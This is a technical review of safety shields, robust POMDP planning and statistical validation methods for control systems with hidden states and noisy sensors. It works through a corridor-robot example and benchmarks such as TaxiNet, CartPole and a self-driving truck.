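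1. For every state s and observation o, count how often the sensor reported o in state s, and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of that report. The method uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which keep their promised coverage at any sample size. If the corridor sensor is right in 90 of 100 tests, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.824 to 0.951. With 900 of 1,000, it runs from about 0.88 to 0.92.
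2. Tighten the intervals, using the fact that the probabilities in each state add up to one. If one of two observations has an interval of 0.65 to 0.95 and the other has a probability of at most 0.30, the first must have at least 0.70.
3. Compute an ordinary shield for visible states, which lists the allowed actions in each state.
4. During the run, track a set of beliefs instead of one. After each action and observation, the new set must contain every belief that Bayes' rule can produce from any belief in the old set and any observation probabilities within the intervals.
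5. Allow an action only if, under every belief in the set, the visible-state shield would allow it with probability at least β.

Suppose the sensor in the corridor example has an accuracy somewhere between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability that the pit is on the left starts at 0.5. One reading of "left" raises that probability to between 0.80 and 0.95, a second to between 0.941 and 0.997, and a third to at least 0.985. With β = 0.95, the robot may enter the right corridor after the third reading, when the lower bound first exceeds β.

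Tracking the exact set is impractical in larger models. Each extreme belief can lead to several new ones, depending on which ends of the intervals apply, so their number can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Scarbro and Mangal therefore store only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. With 16 states, the shield solves 32 linear programs, one for each bound.

Bayes' rule is not linear, so it needs some rewriting first. The weighting step multiplies a predicted probability y by an observation probability w, and both are uncertain. If y is at least L and w is at least w⁻, then (y − L)(w − w⁻) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

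yw ≥ w⁻y + Lw − Lw⁻.

The right-hand side is linear in y and w. Three similar inequalities use the other combinations of bounds, and the linear program replaces the product with all four. The normalising step divides by a sum, but a standard change of variables, the Charnes–Cooper transformation, removes this division without changing the answer.

The resulting set contains every belief that the intervals allow and usually some that they don't, which can only make the shield stricter. In the two-state corridor example, the shield is no stricter than it needs to be. On an aircraft taxiing task, the worst-case probability of safety from the linear programs was on average 0.048 lower than the worst among sampled beliefs. Part of this gap may be due to the samples missing the true worst case. But with β = 0.95, a gap of that size is enough to block an action that is really 99 percent safe.

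### What the guarantee is worth

Let γ be the lowest probability with which an action from the visible-state shield keeps the system in its safe set. If the true observation probabilities lie within the intervals, each step is safe with probability at least βγ, so a run of H steps is safe with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guarantee over 20 steps is 0.36. Raising it to 0.99 would require β = 0.9995. The multiplication is also valid only if a system that leaves the safe set cannot return. Otherwise, runs that left and came back could make up most of the belief and mask a danger to the runs that never left.

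A second probability, λ, is the chance, over random test data, that every interval contains its true value. With 16 states and 16 observations there are 256 intervals, so for λ = 0.95 the union bound allows each interval an error probability of only 0.0002. Scarbro and Mangal's experiments use a significance level of 0.05. If that level applies to each interval separately, the union bound gives no guarantee that all 256 intervals contain their true values.

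The observed safety rates were far higher than the guaranteed ones. With β = 0.95, 66 percent of taxiing runs avoided failure, compared with the guaranteed 36 percent. On a grid task with 25 steps, the observed rate was 94 percent and the guaranteed rate was 28 percent.

Confidence intervals measure the error from having a limited number of tests, but they are little help when conditions change. If the designer collects 1,000 readings in clear weather, the interval of 0.88 to 0.92 will not contain the sensor's accuracy of 0.70 in fog. The intervals also don't show whether the sensor repeats its errors in the same place. A sensor that is always wrong at one pair of corridors in ten, and always right at the others, also has an accuracy of 0.90. Three agreeing readings then leave a risk of 0.10, but the interval shield calculates a risk of at most 0.015.

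### Four benchmarks and five shields

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated tasks. In TaxiNet (16 states, 16 observations), an aircraft must stay close to the centre line of a runway. In CartPole (82 states, 82 observations), a cart balances a pole. Obstacle (50 states, 3 observations) and Refuel (344 states, 29 observations) are grid tasks adapted from the earlier tests of support shields, with noisier or less informative observations. TaxiNet's error rates come from a real vision system, CartPole's come from a network trained for the purpose, and those for Obstacle and Refuel are invented.

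The five shields differ in how they represent the state. One uses only the latest observation. The single-belief shield tracks an ordinary belief with the estimated error rates. The interval shield tracks the bounds described above, and a variant that requires less computation tracks 500 sampled beliefs instead. The fifth is the support shield of Carr, Junges and colleagues.

A neural network trained without a shield proposed the actions. When the shield blocked a proposal, the system took a random allowed action instead. If the shield allowed no action, the run counted as stuck. Each condition had 200 runs. The first table gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck. For each shield, it uses whichever of nine β values produced the fewest failures. The observation probabilities in these runs were drawn at random from within the intervals.

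| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too many supports |

On TaxiNet, the interval shield's failure rate was 10 percentage points lower than the single-belief shield's. When an optimiser chose the observation probabilities to cause failures, the gap was about the same (27 against 37.5 percent). Each gap is just over two standard errors. Other results weaken the evidence for this advantage. Raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 increased the interval shield's failure rate from 25.5 to 34 percent, close to the single-belief shield's 35.5. The increase may be due to chance,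 or the random replacement actions may do harm. In a separate test that varied the width of the intervals, the lowest failure rates were 27 percent for the interval shield and 29.5 percent for the single-belief shield, and the single-belief shield completed far more runs.

The difference in failures is clearer on Obstacle, but much of it comes from runs that got stuck. Among the other runs, 28 percent failed with the interval shield and 34 percent with the single-belief shield.

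The support shield has no winning region on TaxiNet, so it should allow no actions, which leaves the 9 percent of runs that failed unexplained. On Obstacle, its few failures may come from the estimated error rates. A misreading that never occurred in the data has an estimated probability of zero, so if it does occur, the support can exclude the true state.

The ranking changes if the designer wants completed runs. The next table gives the percentage of runs that finished safely, with β chosen to maximise that percentage.

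| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | 36 | 9.5 | 98.5 | 97 |
| Single belief | 63 | 42 | 98.5 | 62 |
| Sampled beliefs | 60 | 32.5 | 99.5 | 18.5 |
| Interval | 53 | 31 | too slow | too slow |
| Support | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | too many supports |

The single-belief shield did best on the two tasks where the interval shield could run. On TaxiNet, lowering its β from 0.95 to 0.90 reduced the share of runs that got stuck from 15.5 to 1 percent and left failures almost unchanged. In CartPole, one observation nearly identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters.

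On Refuel, the simplest shield completed 97 percent of runs and failed in 3 percent. This is probably because the controller was already fairly safe and the shield, at β = 0.5, seldom interfered. The comparison has no unshielded runs, so we can't tell from it how much any of the shields contributed.

Computing time limits the interval shield to small models. It took 83 milliseconds per step on TaxiNet, compared with 21 for the sampled version and 0.009 for the single-belief shield. It was impractical even on CartPole, which has 82 states. The sampled version ran on all four tasks, taking 384 milliseconds per step on Refuel, but it has no guarantee because it can miss the worst belief.

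### Conformal sets instead of beliefs

Scarbro, Mangal and others proposed a different shield in 2025, based on conformal prediction. For each image, the vision system outputs a set of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The shield blocks every action that would be unsafe in any state in the set. It does not use earlier images, and it treats all states in the set alike.

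In a comparison on TaxiNet with simulated images, the conformal shield at a 99.5 percent confidence level failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent. The interval shield failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46. At 95 percent confidence, the conformal shield never got stuck, but 75 percent of its runs failed. The length of the runs helps to explain this. If misses are independent, a set with 95 percent coverage misses the true state at least once in 20 steps in 64 percent of runs. The single-belief shield completed the most runs safely, 38 percent, against 25 for the conformal shield and 22 for the interval shield. (The paper states 200 runs for each, but the confidence intervals it gives for the belief-based shields match 100.)

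Conformal coverage can also fail when a new controller visits different states from those in the calibration data. The intervals don't have this weakness, because they describe the sensor separately in each state. Scarbro and Mangal assumed no such change in their experiment, so it doesn't test this advantage.

### One unknown sensor, or a new one at every step

The interval model is an example of a robust POMDP, in which the designer specifies a set of possible probabilities and judges a policy by its performance under the worst of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) introduces the version with visible states, where this uncertainty set might contain all transition probabilities consistent with a dataset. Researchers often describe the problem as a game in which an opponent called nature picks the probabilities.

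The unknown probabilities in a model may stay fixed, or they may change at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade causes drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind changes the probabilities during the flight.

In the corridor example too, the risk depends on whether the sensor's accuracy can change between readings. Suppose the readings are "left, right, left, left". If the accuracy is unknown but fixed, the "right" reading cancels one "left" reading, which leaves a lead of two and a worst-case risk of 0.059. If the accuracy can change, the worst case is an accuracy of 0.80 for the three "left" readings and 0.95 for the "right" one. The odds that the pit is on the left are then 4³/19 ≈ 3.4 to 1, so entering the right corridor has a risk of 0.23.

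Scarbro and Mangal's shield assumes that the sensor's error rates can change over time. This assumption covers more situations and is easier to compute with, because the shield can update its bounds without reprocessing the whole history. But if the real sensor's error rates are fixed, the shield is stricter than necessary. In their tests, the average gap between the calculated and sampled worst cases rose from 0.048 with changing error rates to 0.063 with fixed ones.

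Part of the strictness comes from applying the limit after every history. The rule "enter on a lead of two" has a risk of at most 0.059 when calculated from the start of the run, even if the accuracy changes, because the risk is highest when the accuracy stays at 0.80 throughout. The history with a risk of 0.23 is possible, but the changes in accuracy that produce it also make other histories safer.

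When the state is visible and nature chooses separately for each state and action, fixed and changing probabilities give the same best achievable value for discounted or finite-horizon rewards. An agent then needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. Bovy and colleagues prove that this equality can fail when the state is hidden. In their example, the best value is 66⅔ against a fixed nature and 65½ against a changing one. The value can also depend on whether nature chooses before or after it sees the agent's action. In another of their examples, the two orders give values of 150 and 30.

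Published algorithms make different assumptions about whether the unknown model stays fixed or changes, often without stating them. One paper defined its problem with a fixed unknown model but solved the version in which the model changes. Anyone comparing two robust planners therefore has to check first that they solve the same problem.

In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) prove that the changing version is equivalent to a game between two players who may both have incomplete information. Deciding whether an agent can stay safe forever with probability one is EXPTIME-complete, as it is when the probabilities are known. Whether it can do so with a probability above a given threshold is undecidable. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) studies the same kind of game for rewards.

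### How much error a policy can tolerate

A designer can also account for the uncertainty when computing the policy. In 2021, Cubuktepe and colleagues computed robust policies with finite memory for uncertain POMDPs. In 2025, Galesloot and colleagues found such policies by repeatedly choosing a pessimistic model and solving it. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) uses gradient methods to search for them.

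These methods all need a range of probabilities as input, which designers often don't have. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a tolerable range from a finished policy, an assumed sensor model and the largest acceptable loss of value. It finds the largest δ such that the loss stays acceptable when every observation probability may be wrong by up to δ.

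For a corridor robot with an assumed accuracy of 0.90 and a risk limit of 0.05, a lead of two readings meets the limit if (p/(1 − p))² ≥ 19. The accuracy p can therefore fall to 0.813, which gives a tolerance δ of 0.087. With a lead of three, p can fall to 0.727, which doubles δ to 0.173.

A larger δ gives nature more options, so the worst-case value cannot rise. The algorithm therefore uses bisection, repeatedly testing the δ halfway between one known to be acceptable and one known to be too large. Each test requires finding the worst sensor model for that δ. If nature may change the sensor, this takes polynomial time, because nature's worst choice depends only on the policy's current memory, not the full history. For the corridor rule, that memory is the current lead. If the sensor is fixed, the time can grow exponentially.

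δ is never larger for a changing sensor than for a fixed one, so a designer can use the changing-sensor value as a safe estimate. In one example, a rover can cross sand whose grains are large and smooth or small and angular, but gets stuck in the other two kinds. If the grains are large and angular, misreading only the texture sends the rover into the sand, while misreading the size as well keeps it out. A fixed sensor misreads texture at the same rate whether or not the size reading is correct, but a changing sensor can make texture errors only when the size reading is correct and the error does harm. For a 10 percent loss of value, δ is 0.108 with the fixed sensor and 0.101 with the changing one.

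Some policies tolerate only small errors in the sensor model. In the tiger problem, errors of 0.015 in the observation probabilities can reduce the policy's value by a quarter. In another test, Kraske and colleagues compared two inspection policies that both pass about one faulty part in 100. The policy designed for a machine with 90 percent accuracy tolerates much larger errors than the one that relies on a machine with 99 percent accuracy. The corridor example suggests a reason. With a 99 percent sensor, a five-point drop in accuracy raises the risk after a single reading from 0.01 to 0.06, while with a 90 percent sensor and a lead of two, the same drop raises the risk from 0.012 to 0.030.

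The method for changing sensors handled a rock-collecting problem with 16,385 states in 31 minutes. The method for fixed sensors took three and a half hours on a version with 6,273 states and ran out of memory on some small tiger problems.

Both assume that any observation with zero probability in the model stays impossible. If the designer has modelled the corridor robot's close inspection as perfect, the analysis excludes inspection errors, however large δ is. A designer who doubts such a sensor has to give its errors a small positive probability first.

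### Deliberate attacks

An attacker who can alter the readings is more dangerous than a poor sensor. Even with a sensor accuracy of 0.80, more looks make the corridor robot safer. But an attacker who chooses every reading can report "left" each time, so further looks don't help. Safety then depends on limiting how much the attacker can change.

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, limit how much an attacker can change camera images. Their policy estimates the state from the image, then chooses an action. For a given size of change, they bound the state estimates an attacker could cause and derive the actions the policy could take. They simulate every trajectory these actions could produce and check that none reaches an unsafe state. The largest change for which this holds is the policy's certified tolerance.

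The certificate holds for a known starting state, a limited number of steps and a deterministic environment. The number of possible futures can also grow quickly. For example, an attacker who can force either of two actions at each of 20 steps creates about a million.

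## Testing a claim of safety

Every guarantee described so far depends on assumptions. Someone judging a finished system can start by listing them and choosing a check for each.

| Assumption | Methods that need it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model lists every possible transition | Belief-support shields | Record runs along with the true states, and look for transitions missing from the model |
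| Disturbances and sensor errors stay within their bounds | Tubes and predictive filters | Test whether errors within the bounds can explain the recorded runs |
| The observation probabilities are right | Beliefs and risk limits | Count readings in each known state, and repeat them in one place to find errors that recur |
| Old evidence fades | Policies with a short window | Update two different starting beliefs with the same record, and measure how fast they converge |
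| Calibration data resemble deployment | Conformal margins | Score new runs and rank them among the recorded ones |

The last check only requires counting how many new runs have scores above the margin. Suppose the margin is the largest of 99 recorded scores. If 100 new runs come from the same conditions, there is only a 3 percent chance that five or more will exceed it.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) starts from an ordinary model and uses a linear program to find small uncertainty sets that account for every measured run. A tester can compare these sets with the bounds the designer assumed. If the program adjusts d set sizes to fit n runs, the sets cover a new run with probability at least 1 − d/(n + 1) on average. For a simulated pendulum with d = 5, 500 runs are enough to establish 95 percent coverage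 with near certainty, and 98 percent takes about 1,160. The runs must be independent and resemble later use, so if an engineer picks unusually vigorous test movements, the guarantee covers only movements of that kind.

When the state is hidden, a model can explain the sensor readings and still be wrong about the state. Lützow and colleagues therefore distinguish trace conformance, where the model can reproduce each sequence of readings, from simulation conformance, where it can also reproduce the true states. The model of the cart with the slowly drifting sensor passes the test of trace conformance, because an accurate sensor and a slightly stronger wind would have produced the same readings. It fails the test of simulation conformance once an engineer measures the cart's position with another instrument.

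Even without a second instrument, a tester can use the readings to detect some errors that exceed their assumed bounds. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) calculates the smallest increase in the error bounds that lets at least one position fit all the readings. If any increase is needed, at least one reading's error exceeded its bound. The test can miss a wrong bound, because several bad readings may all fit the same false position.

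### Testing the estimator before the controller

A good controller seldom fails, but its estimator makes an error at every step, so each run contains much more information about the estimator.

If the estimator outputs a set, the tester counts the runs in which the true state leaves that set at any step. The set's size also matters, since a set that covers the whole range of states always contains the true one. *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data* (2026) therefore counts a run as a violation if the state leaves the set or the set grows past a stated diameter. It uses 2,500 new runs in each of 15 repetitions.

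*Uniform High-Probability ISS Tubes for Sampled-Data State Estimation* (2026) tests a tube with 500 random runs and 195 chosen to be difficult, and the error never leaves the tube. The paper doesn't treat the difficult runs as a worst case, because the output changed faster in some of the random runs. The error reached 99 percent of the tube's width at the start but at most 21 percent after the first 0.75 seconds, so from then on the tube was almost five times as wide as necessary for these runs.

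A Kalman filter outputs a mean and a covariance P, and the test is whether its errors are as large as P implies. For an error vector e, the normalised estimation error squared is

eᵀP⁻¹e,

or the squared error divided by the variance when there is only one state variable. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that for a correctly tuned filter, this number follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are state variables. Its average is then the number of state variables.

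The cart's filter reports a variance of 0.0039 after each reading. Suppose an engineer makes 100 separate runs, measures the true position at step 50 of each, and divides the squared error of the filter's position estimate by 0.0039. If the filter is correct, the average of the 100 results lies between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95 percent of such tests. If the sensor's standard deviation is 0.15 rather than the assumed 0.10, the expected average is 1.78, and the test detects the fault about 98 percent of the time.

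With the cart held at its tightened limit, the same fault raises the risk at each step from 1 to about 1.9 percent. An engineer who counted violations only at step 50 would expect about two in 100 runs instead of one, which is too small a difference to reveal the fault.

An average below 0.74 would mean the filter overstates its errors. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) calls such a filter underconfident. The cart would keep a larger margin than it needs. The 100 errors have to come from separate runs, because successive errors within one run are correlated.

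The true state often can't be measured, but the tester can square the difference between each reading and its predicted value, then divide by the predicted variance of that difference. For a correct filter, the differences are independent from step to step, so a single run is enough. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes a test that averages the scaled squares over a window of time. For 100 steps of the cart, the acceptable range for the average is again 0.74 to 1.30, and the noisier sensor gives about 1.95.

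This second test misses a constant offset. If the sensor always reads 0.5 too low, the estimate also settles 0.5 too low, and the readings match their predictions again. The average returns to 1, while the test against the true position would give about 65. At least some tests therefore need an independent measurement of the state.

For a finite model, the tester can compare the belief with the true state without waiting for a robot to fall. Suppose the corridor robot stops 1,000 times at a lead of two, and an inspector looks for the pit each time. If the sensor is 90 percent accurate, as the model assumes, the pit should be in the supposedly safe corridor about 12 times. If the sensor is only 80 percent accurate, the count will be about 59.

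### Counting runs

If a system fails with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with no failures at 95 percent confidence, which is close to 3/n. Hanley published this approximation in 1983 as the "rule of three", and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons. After 100 runs without failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. ConstrainedZero failed once in 100 runs on LightDark, so its true failure rate there could be as high as 4.7 percent at the same confidence level.

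The table gives the number of runs needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below a given value.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The tester has to choose the column before the test begins. Someone who plans 2,995 runs, sees a failure and then keeps extending the test until the system passes has given it several chances. If the designer changes the controller after a failure, the count restarts at zero.

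*Sample size required for no failures*, a manual page for the Python library *reliability*, also gives 2,995 as the number of LEDs to test for 99.9 percent reliability. According to the page, 999 LEDs are enough if each runs for three lifetimes. That holds only when the failure rate stays constant over time, and a hidden defect breaks this condition. If one wheel in ten is cracked and only cracked wheels break, 3,000 trips on a single sound wheel give no information about the cracked ones, so the tester needs many wheels as well as many trips.

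### Failures too rare to count

Some systems must be far safer than we can verify with any feasible number of runs. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that estimating a probability of one in a billion by plain simulation takes billions of simulated encounters.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more common in the simulator and correcting for the change. If the real world produces a run with probability p and the altered simulator produces it with probability q, the tester counts a failure in that run as p/q instead of 1. The average over all runs, with safe runs counted as 0, estimates the true failure probability.

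The corridor robot with a required lead of three falls once in 730 crossings on average. Plain simulation needs about 73,000 crossings to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10 percent. The tester can instead simulate a sensor that is right only 10 percent of the time. The robot then falls in nearly every run, always after three more wrong readings than right ones. The real sensor produces any such run (0.1/0.9)³ = 1/729 as often, so each simulated fall counts as 1/729 of a fall. With this weighting, the estimate from a single run has a standard error of about 4 percent.

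The method depends on making every important kind of failure more common. If dirt on the lens makes each reading repeat the first in 1 percent of runs, the true risk is 0.0024. If the tester alters the sensor's accuracy but leaves dirt at 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 simulated runs include no dirty lens. In that case, the estimate stays near 0.0014, and the results vary so little that nothing looks wrong. When a dirty lens appears, a single fall counts 81 times as much as the others.

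*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights by drawing some of the samples from the original distribution. If half the samples come from that distribution, no run can have a weight above 2. The tester still needs enough runs to encounter the overlooked failure.

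Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. A reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances and earns more reward for probable ones. If a run ends without a failure, the agent receives a penalty, which is larger the further the system stayed from failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats this search as a separate task from estimating the probability of failure.

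Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied adaptive stress testing to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and noise shifts where the truck perceives it to be. Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts the failure rate under that noise model below about 0.15 percent. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. A second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. These collisions occurred under much more probable noise and were more varied, while stress testing tended to repeat one pattern. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, so Warner and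 colleagues attribute only the other five to the planner.

Both methods choose the noise to cause collisions, so neither 94.6 percent nor nine in 300 estimates how often the truck would crash. The noise model also scores each step separately. The collisions required noise that kept shifting the other vehicle's apparent position to the left, which is extremely improbable if the errors are independent, but a misaligned camera could cause this on every trip. Warner and colleagues did not compare their simulated noise with a real sensor's.

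Real tests can support such simulations, as they did for ACAS X, a collision warning system for aircraft that chooses its advice from a belief stored as weighted samples. Its developers simulated encounters using models built from nine months of radar tracks, and flew 279 scripted encounters with one version. These were far too few to measure collision risk, but Katz and colleagues report that the flights helped validate the simulator and uncovered several performance problems. Nine months of evaluation in ordinary airspace then led to further changes in the alerts and the tracking.

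### Failures, stuck runs and completed tasks

A system that blocks every action never fails, so a failure rate means little without the share of runs that completed the task. In the corridor example, suppose the robot may look at most five times. The outcomes in percent are:

| Rule | Fell | Ran out of time | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter on a lead of one | 10.0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Enter on a lead of two | 1.2 | 3.2 | 95.6 |
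| Enter on a lead of three | 0.1 | 7.3 | 92.6 |
| Enter on a lead of four | 0.01 | 34.4 | 65.6 |
| Never enter | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A tester who reports only falls will prefer the robot that never enters, and one who reports only crossings will choose a lead of two, however harmful a fall is. Reporting the whole table lets readers decide how to weigh falls against crossings. It also prevents unfair comparisons between one method at a cautious setting and another at a bold one.

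Scarbro and Mangal report failed, stuck and safe runs at nine thresholds, so the earlier comparison of their shields could show that the ranking changes with the threshold. They count a run as safe if it reaches the time limit without failing or getting stuck, so a corridor robot that kept looking the whole time would count as safe. If the task has a goal, testers should separately count runs that stay safe but never reach it.

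The failure rate published for a threshold should come from runs that were not used to choose that threshold. If nine thresholds each had a true failure rate of 5 percent and each were tested on its own 200 runs, the lowest observed rate would average about 2.8 percent.

Pilots who receive too many needless alerts from ACAS X stop trusting it, so its developers measured the rate of alerts in harmless encounters as well as the risk of collision.

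### Choosing a benchmark

A benchmark for hidden states is useful only if agents would do better by seeing more of the state. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this by training similar agents with more and less information and comparing their rewards. Many popular tasks that hide a simulated robot's speed or position did poorly on this test. In several of them, an agent with memory and partial observations beat a memoryless agent that saw everything, so something other than missing information was limiting the agents' performance. Widening the neural network also improved results on one of these tasks, and in a careless comparison that gain could be mistaken for better memory.

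The same test works for safety if the tester compares failures instead of rewards. The best comparison is with an agent that remembers everything relevant, because an agent that sees the full state may set an impossible standard. For example, a corridor robot that could see the pit would never fall. A robot that can't see the pit but remembers earlier readings can wait until one answer leads the other by two readings. This cuts its risk from 10 percent to 1.2 percent, but no amount of memory can bring the risk to zero.

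By this standard, Scarbro and Mangal's CartPole test provides little evidence about hidden states, because all their shields did about equally well. The original Refuel task was also too easy, since a trained controller solved it almost perfectly without a shield. Scarbro and Mangal therefore hid whether the rover had crashed and whether it had any fuel left. Even then, a shield that used only the latest observation completed nearly every run.

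Obstacle and TaxiNet are better tests because shields that tracked a belief completed far more runs on both than a shield without memory. The version of LightDark with an unsafe region beside the spot with the best readings is also useful because the robot has to approach the danger to learn its own position. The hot-plate task is a clear test for hazards the sensor can't detect, since adding an infrared camera changed what the filter did.
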